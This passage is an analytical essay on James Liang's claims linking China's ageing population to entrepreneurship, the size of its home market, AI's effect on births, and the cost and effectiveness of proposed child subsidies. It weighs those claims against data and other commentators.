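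A country's age structure accounted for 23% of the variation in the data and a person's own age for only 9%, so most of the difference between countries did not come from young people being more entrepreneurial. The pattern also held for founders who planned to hire more than ten people or to offer a new product, so it was not limited to small shops in poor countries.

Comparing countries can rule out some explanations. Today's start-ups could not have caused the birth rates of thirty years ago, and Liang and colleagues found similar results after controlling for income, growth, education, the cost of registering a firm and property rights. When they compared each country with itself over time, the estimates were less precise but still significant. Among rich countries, though, the relationship was weaker, and it was not statistically significant in 2010 alone.

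The comparison cannot show why older countries have fewer founders. Liang and his co-authors acknowledge they have no direct evidence on creativity or blocked promotion. Differences in culture or finance that accompany low birth rates could produce some of the same pattern. In *From Population Growth to Firm Demographics*, Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania find that slower population growth in the United States can explain the fall in its rate of new firms. This supports the link within a single country, but their explanation relies on firms ageing and does not require older workers to block younger ones.

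Japan is Liang's favourite example. He told Analyse Podcast that it has no successful start-ups like those of Silicon Valley, and that South Korea, about twenty years behind it demographically, has some but fewer than one would expect of such an entrepreneurial people. According to the 2014 paper, half of the ten largest American high-tech companies were founded after 1985, by people who were 28 on average, while none of Japan's top ten had started in the previous forty years. It also reports that the share of Japanese managers under 35 fell from 32% in 1976 to 16% in 1994. This fits the idea of blocked promotion, although the share fell partly because there were fewer young workers.

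Yet Japan was spending about 3% of its GDP on research, more than any other rich country, and had a strong patent record. It struggled to turn ideas into new companies. This supports Liang's point about age and counts against the simpler claim that research effort determines innovation. It also helps reconcile his work with the finding by Acemoglu and colleagues that places with lower birth rates produced more labour-saving patents, since established firms can patent a lot even when few new firms appear.

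Age structure probably explains only part of Japan's difficulty. The estimates in the 2014 paper imply that the rate of entrepreneurship is 61% higher in the United States than in Japan. In the survey, 4.9% of American adults were trying to start a business, compared with 1.9% of Japanese adults. That gap is much larger, though the measure is different. The difference in rank, 31% against 34%, also seems small given how much the theory depends on it.

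Liang calls China the opposite of Japan, "very young demographically". That was truer twenty years ago than it is now that 23% of the population is aged 60 or over. China's electric-car industry took off while the country's labour supply was shrinking, from 1.01 billion in 2013 to 965 million in 2021 by Han and Liu's figures. Liang would answer that the damage comes later, when the small generations reach the age at which people start companies. He may be right, but China's experience so far cannot confirm it.

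AI also changes the advice that follows from this mechanism. Liang expects internships and junior jobs to become scarce, so a larger young generation would mean more people competing for fewer places to learn. Firms could promote young people faster without any extra births. Later retirement would help to pay for pensions, but on Liang's theory it would also keep older people in posts that the young need. Mei and colleagues cite an estimate that China would have about 40 million more people at work by 2035 if its older people worked as much as Japan's.

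### The size of the home market

Liang thinks a large home market matters more than it used to. Thirty years ago a company from a small country, such as Finland's Nokia, could lead the world. The leading companies in search, mobile internet and AI now come from the United States and China, he told Analyse Podcast. A digital product costs almost nothing to copy, so a company with more customers can spread its development costs further. Users also improve the product. Unusual searches help Google refine its results, and Liang says users improve Trip.com's service in the same way.

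Both advantages depend on the number of customers, who need not live in the company's country. If a product costs 10 billion yuan to develop, a company with a billion customers needs 10 yuan from each to recover this, whether they live in Chengdu or Jakarta. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, but Google has learned from the searches of most of the rest. The electric car industry, Liang's own example of Chinese success, is an export industry. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that countries with lower birth rates exported more high-tech goods, which is hard to explain if a growing home market is essential.

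A home market matters most when a company is starting out. When Liang co-founded Ctrip in 1999, China had little online payment and poor delivery services. Travel suited these conditions because customers could book by telephone and pay at the hotel. A foreign company would have found this opportunity harder to see, and a Chinese one could grow large before competing abroad. But a country with far fewer than 1.4 billion people can provide such a start. The United States has about 340 million, and even 8 million births a year would eventually sustain around 640 million in China. The shrinking home market is a more serious concern if births keep falling.

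The home market would also matter more if other countries closed their markets to Chinese products. Liang recognises this and argues for openness as well as more births, because even China is small compared with the rest of the world. Openness works much faster than raising births, since a trade agreement can bring in new customers within a few years.

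## AI, births, human control and the case for subsidies

Liang also makes two arguments that grow stronger as AI improves. He thinks AI will push births down further, and that a country with too few people will hand its decisions over to machines. Both claims are compatible with his concession that AI can replace most human jobs, so his case for paying parents now depends more on them.

### How AI could reduce births

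Liang set out the first claim in his column of 9 March 2026, whose title translates as "The fertility crisis in the AI era and a systematic response". According to Caixin's abstract, he called on the central government to ease "three mismatches" with strong support for parents. A commentary he wrote in May, Caixin's *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust* (2026), names them:

- Timing: the best years for having children are also the years in which people have to establish a career.
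- Costs and benefits: parents pay to raise a child, while the whole of society benefits.
- Location: local governments pay for much of the support, but talented people often move away and work elsewhere.

AI mainly worsens the mismatch in timing. As it automates routine tasks, firms offer fewer entry-level jobs and pay less for them, while skilled jobs require constant retraining. According to the commentary, chatbots and virtual companions also take up time, and parents spend more on education to prepare their children for a harder job market. The other two mismatches are much older than AI. AI may even shrink the one between costs and benefits, because children will probably pay less tax on wages if machines do most jobs by the time they grow up.

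In his late-October column, Liang blamed longer education for later marriage. He reported that women's average age at first marriage rose from 23.3 in 2000 to 28.0 in 2020, and that their average age at first birth rose from 24.3 in 2006 to 27.2 in 2020 and 28.6 in 2024. Most of this happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so generative AI can at most have prolonged an existing trend.

Delaying births lowers the total fertility rate even if women eventually have just as many children. Between 2020 and 2024, the average age at first birth rose by 0.35 years each year, which would make each year's first births roughly a third fewer than if the age had held steady. Some of China's shortfall would disappear once the age stopped rising, provided the women who waited still had their children.

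There is some evidence that AI hurts junior workers most. Caixin's *How AI Is Squeezing Young People’s Family Plans* (2025) cites a Harvard paper by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger on nearly 285,000 companies and 62 million employees in the United States. They found that since early 2023 generative AI has affected junior employees far more than senior ones. Their study covers only jobs, so it is still an inference that fewer first jobs lead to fewer births.

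Liang's remedy is to let people start a family before a career, provided the state pays most of the cost. He wrote in October that few occupations will last a lifetime, so people have less reason to settle into one before having children, and that raising children develops empathy and judgement. This proposal fits awkwardly with his plan for education. He told Analyse Podcast that everyone should get a general college education and that selection should wait until graduate school. This would spare families years of exam pressure, but it would move the fiercest competition to people's twenties, when he wants more of them to have children.

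Liang told Gordon that AI might also give young people "more time and financial help to raise bigger families". Gordon notes that some workplace data suggest AI leads people to work longer hours instead. The effect on births is not yet known, and will depend on whether employers use the gains from AI to shorten hours and on how much of the income reaches young people.

Emma Zang, a sociologist at Yale, shares Liang's worry about young workers. Her South China Morning Post article, *Why China’s AI automation push is a risky social experiment* (2026), appeared two weeks after his March column. China installed more than half of the world's new robots in 2024, partly to relieve its labour shortage, and Zang warns that this automation may be eroding stable jobs for the young. She argues that without better wages, housing and childcare, automation "could entrench a low-fertility crisis", as quoted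 in the news aggregator Feedbagel's *China's AI automation push risks worsening youth job instability and fertility crisis*.

In *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?*, Zang explains how China can be short of workers and jobs at the same time. Many low- and mid-skilled jobs stay vacant, while automation removes the office jobs that graduates want. She thinks the government can pursue any two of higher productivity, better welfare and more births, but cannot afford all three. Gains from AI could in principle pay for them, though she considers this uncertain.

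Zang would put productivity and welfare first, while reducing the obstacles to having children that come from housing, childcare and the division of work between men and women. Liang wants to pay for births immediately. They agree that the central government should bear more of the cost because many local governments are deep in debt.

### Whether fewer people means less control over AI

Liang warned Gordon, in remarks published in July 2026, that without more people "we'll just yield our control to AI". He explained his reasons more fully in an Analyse Podcast episode published that June. He described three possible futures, in which humans remain in charge, AI looks after them as a mother does her children (an idea he attributes to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton), or AI keeps them as pets or slaves. To avoid the last two, he said, humanity needs a large, well-educated and hard-working population.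 In his view, small countries can only buy American or Chinese products and leave most critical decisions to those two countries. He fears that even the United States and China will lack the brainpower to manage innovation if their populations shrink too.

A shortage of people does encourage organisations to delegate decisions to machines, because it makes human judgement more expensive. But they will also delegate when AI is cheaper or faster, however many people are available. Suppose a clerk earns 50 yuan an hour and decides ten loan applications an hour, at 5 yuan each, while AI can decide them for 0.05 yuan each. If a larger population halved the clerk's wage, AI would still be 50 times cheaper.

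China is already an example. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* reports that unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, is about three times the overall urban rate of around 5%. Chinese technology companies have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI and clearly not because of a shortage of young people.

Liang's argument about supervision is stronger, since someone has to check what AI does. But his own forecast suggests that population makes little difference even to supervision. He expects digital brainpower to overtake the human total in 10 to 15 years, which would require it to grow by a factor of about 1.8 to 4 every year. At that pace, doubling the world's population would delay the crossover by six months to just over a year.

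Rules can affect delegation to AI much sooner. Farquharson (2026) translates guidelines of 23 October in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, in which China's State Council tells local governments to "exercise prudence over the scope, intensity and pace" of AI in labour-intensive industries. The guidelines are meant to protect jobs, but a government could also require human approval for important decisions. It would then need enough people qualified to give that approval, which supports Liang's call for an educated population more than his call for a larger one. If China's population halved, it would still be about twice that of the United States, which Liang counts among the countries that can manage AI.

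### What the subsidies would cost

Liang told Gordon that every 1% of GDP spent on families raises the fertility rate by about 0.1. One more child per woman would therefore cost 10% of GDP and bring China close to replacement level. He acknowledged this sounds like a lot but said that in China "it's about two years of economic growth".

The cost recurs every year, so China could not pay it off with two years of growth. Comparing the cost to years of growth makes sense only because growth raises GDP permanently. If GDP grows by 5% a year and the state spends 10% of it on families every year, the amount left for everything else will always be about 2.2 years behind where it would have been. At the 3.5% to 4% growth that Zang expected for 2026, the lag is about three years. A rich country could accept this delay, but the same growth is also needed for pensions and care for the old.

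The cost per additional birth is high. If spending 1 per cent of China's GDP, about 1.4 trillion yuan, raised the fertility rate by 0.1, it would produce about 800,000 more births a year. Each would cost around 1.75 million yuan, or 17 times GDP per person, because most of the money would go to parents who would have had their children anyway. Those families would still benefit, so the policy makes more sense if supporting parents is worthwhile in itself.

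In his mid-October column, Liang asked for at least 200,000 yuan per child. With 10 million births a year, this would cost 2 trillion yuan annually, or 1.4% of GDP, slightly less than the 2.13 trillion yuan in tax that China refunded to exporters in 2025. Two weeks later he suggested 2,000 yuan a month until age 18. That adds up to 432,000 yuan per child, about three quarters of what YuWa estimates it costs to raise one. With the same number of births, the scheme would eventually cover 180 million children and cost 4.3 trillion yuan a year, or about 3% of present GDP.

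Liang's October forecasts are much more optimistic than the rule he gave Gordon. By that rule, a subsidy costing 1.4% of GDP would raise the fertility rate by only 0.14. In his October column, Liang predicts that about half as much money, some 100,000 yuan per child, could raise the rate by about 0.3, to 1.30. That is roughly four times the increase the rule implies, and he does not explain the difference.

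Liang would finance the allowances with long-term government bonds, as he had already proposed in December 2025. The state would repay the debt from later taxes, so future taxpayers who benefit from a larger workforce would share the cost. He also expects a larger population to widen the tax base. If AI does most of the work by the time the debt is repaid, the government will have to raise much of the money from the owners of the machines.

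### Whether cash raises births

The table compares Liang's proposals with payments elsewhere in East Asia, using his October figures for the other places. The multiples for China assume GDP per person of about 100,000 yuan.

| Scheme | Total per child (yuan) | Multiple of GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| China, current (300 yuan a month for three years) | 10,800 | 0.1 |
| Japan | 100,000 | 0.46 |
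| Singapore, from 2026 | 330,000 | 0.48 |
| South Korea | 140,000 | 0.58 |
| Taiwan, approved but not yet in effect | 240,000 | 0.91 |
| Liang, mid-October | 200,000 | 2.0 |
| Liang, late October | 432,000 | 4.3 |

South Korea is Liang's best evidence that payments raise fertility. It raised its payments in January 2024, and its fertility rate went from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025. Liang expects 0.90 for 2026. The timing fits his explanation, but couples who had put off marrying during the pandemic could account for some of the rise. The 2025 rate was still slightly below the 0.81 of 2021. Even if the payments caused the whole increase, 0.08 in two years is less than a tenth of the one extra child per woman that China needs.

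Wang Feng, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine, says in the California Post's *China is facing a birthrate crisis* (2026) that no country has raised fertility through government policy. South Korea may yet prove him wrong about small increases, but no place in the table is close to replacement level.

China's own record is weaker evidence. The political scientist Patricia Thornton points out in *Why Xi’s Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing* that the birth rate hit another record low in 2025 despite a range of subsidies and family-friendly measures. But Liang's May commentary puts China's child allowances that year at 0.07% of GDP. By his rule, that would have raised fertility by less than 0.01, far too little to notice.

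But money may not be the main obstacle. ChinaFile's *China’s Birth Crisis Is a Crisis of Faith in the Future* (2025) argues that many young people see no sense in becoming parents when the future looks uncertain. Gordon also cites the economist Claudia Goldin, who traces low birth rates to men doing too little at home when women take jobs. Liang agrees that husbands should do more, but an allowance will not make them. It could ease insecurity, especially if parents could count on a monthly payment until the child turned 18.

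Relative to income, Liang's proposals are at least twice as generous as any other scheme in the table. Disappointing results from smaller payments therefore do not refute him, but South Korea's modest rise does not show that much larger payments would work either. Taiwan's scheme would be a better test if it takes effect.

### The children would arrive late

A child born in 2027 would finish a first degree around 2049 and a master's degree around 2052, but AI is already changing work. So more births now cannot ease today's shortage of entry-level jobs or supply people to supervise AI over the next twenty years.

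What happens after that is very hard to predict. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner suggests that rapid progress in AI could make it impossible to forecast any social trend, including fertility, beyond a certain point. If so, no one can be sure whether China will need the workers of 2049.

Liang's best reply would start from this uncertainty. China cannot later undo a period of low births. If it waits a generation at its present fertility rate to see how AI turns out, it will have about half as many potential mothers, and they will need to have nearly 2 children each just to match today's number of births.

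Paying for births now would be a form of insurance. If AI falls short, China will have more workers and researchers, whose taxes will help repay the bonds. If AI succeeds, China may not need them, but it will be rich enough to carry the debt as long as the government taxes the income from machines.

Liang makes many of the points that support this reply, but he does not make the reply himself. He warns that the number of potential mothers is falling, and he told Analyse Podcast that the recent collapse in births will hit China in about twenty years. But he argues that China will need more people, not just that it might. His October column also says that subsidies would bring a quicker return, since parents would spend the money at once, and calls paying for births China's best "new infrastructure".

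The subsidies are expensive, at 1.75 million yuan per additional birth, and they may not work. The demographer Yi (2026), in *Can China reverse its demographic decline?*, notes that births in 2025 were little more than half the 14.33 million projected when the one-child policy ended. He expects any reversal to be extremely difficult and slow. This is a reason to start early, but also to doubt that cash alone will be enough. Some of Liang's other proposals would cost the state much less, such as flexible working, less exam pressure and access to assisted reproduction for single women. China could adopt these now and increase its cash payments in stages as evidence comes in from South Korea and Taiwan.
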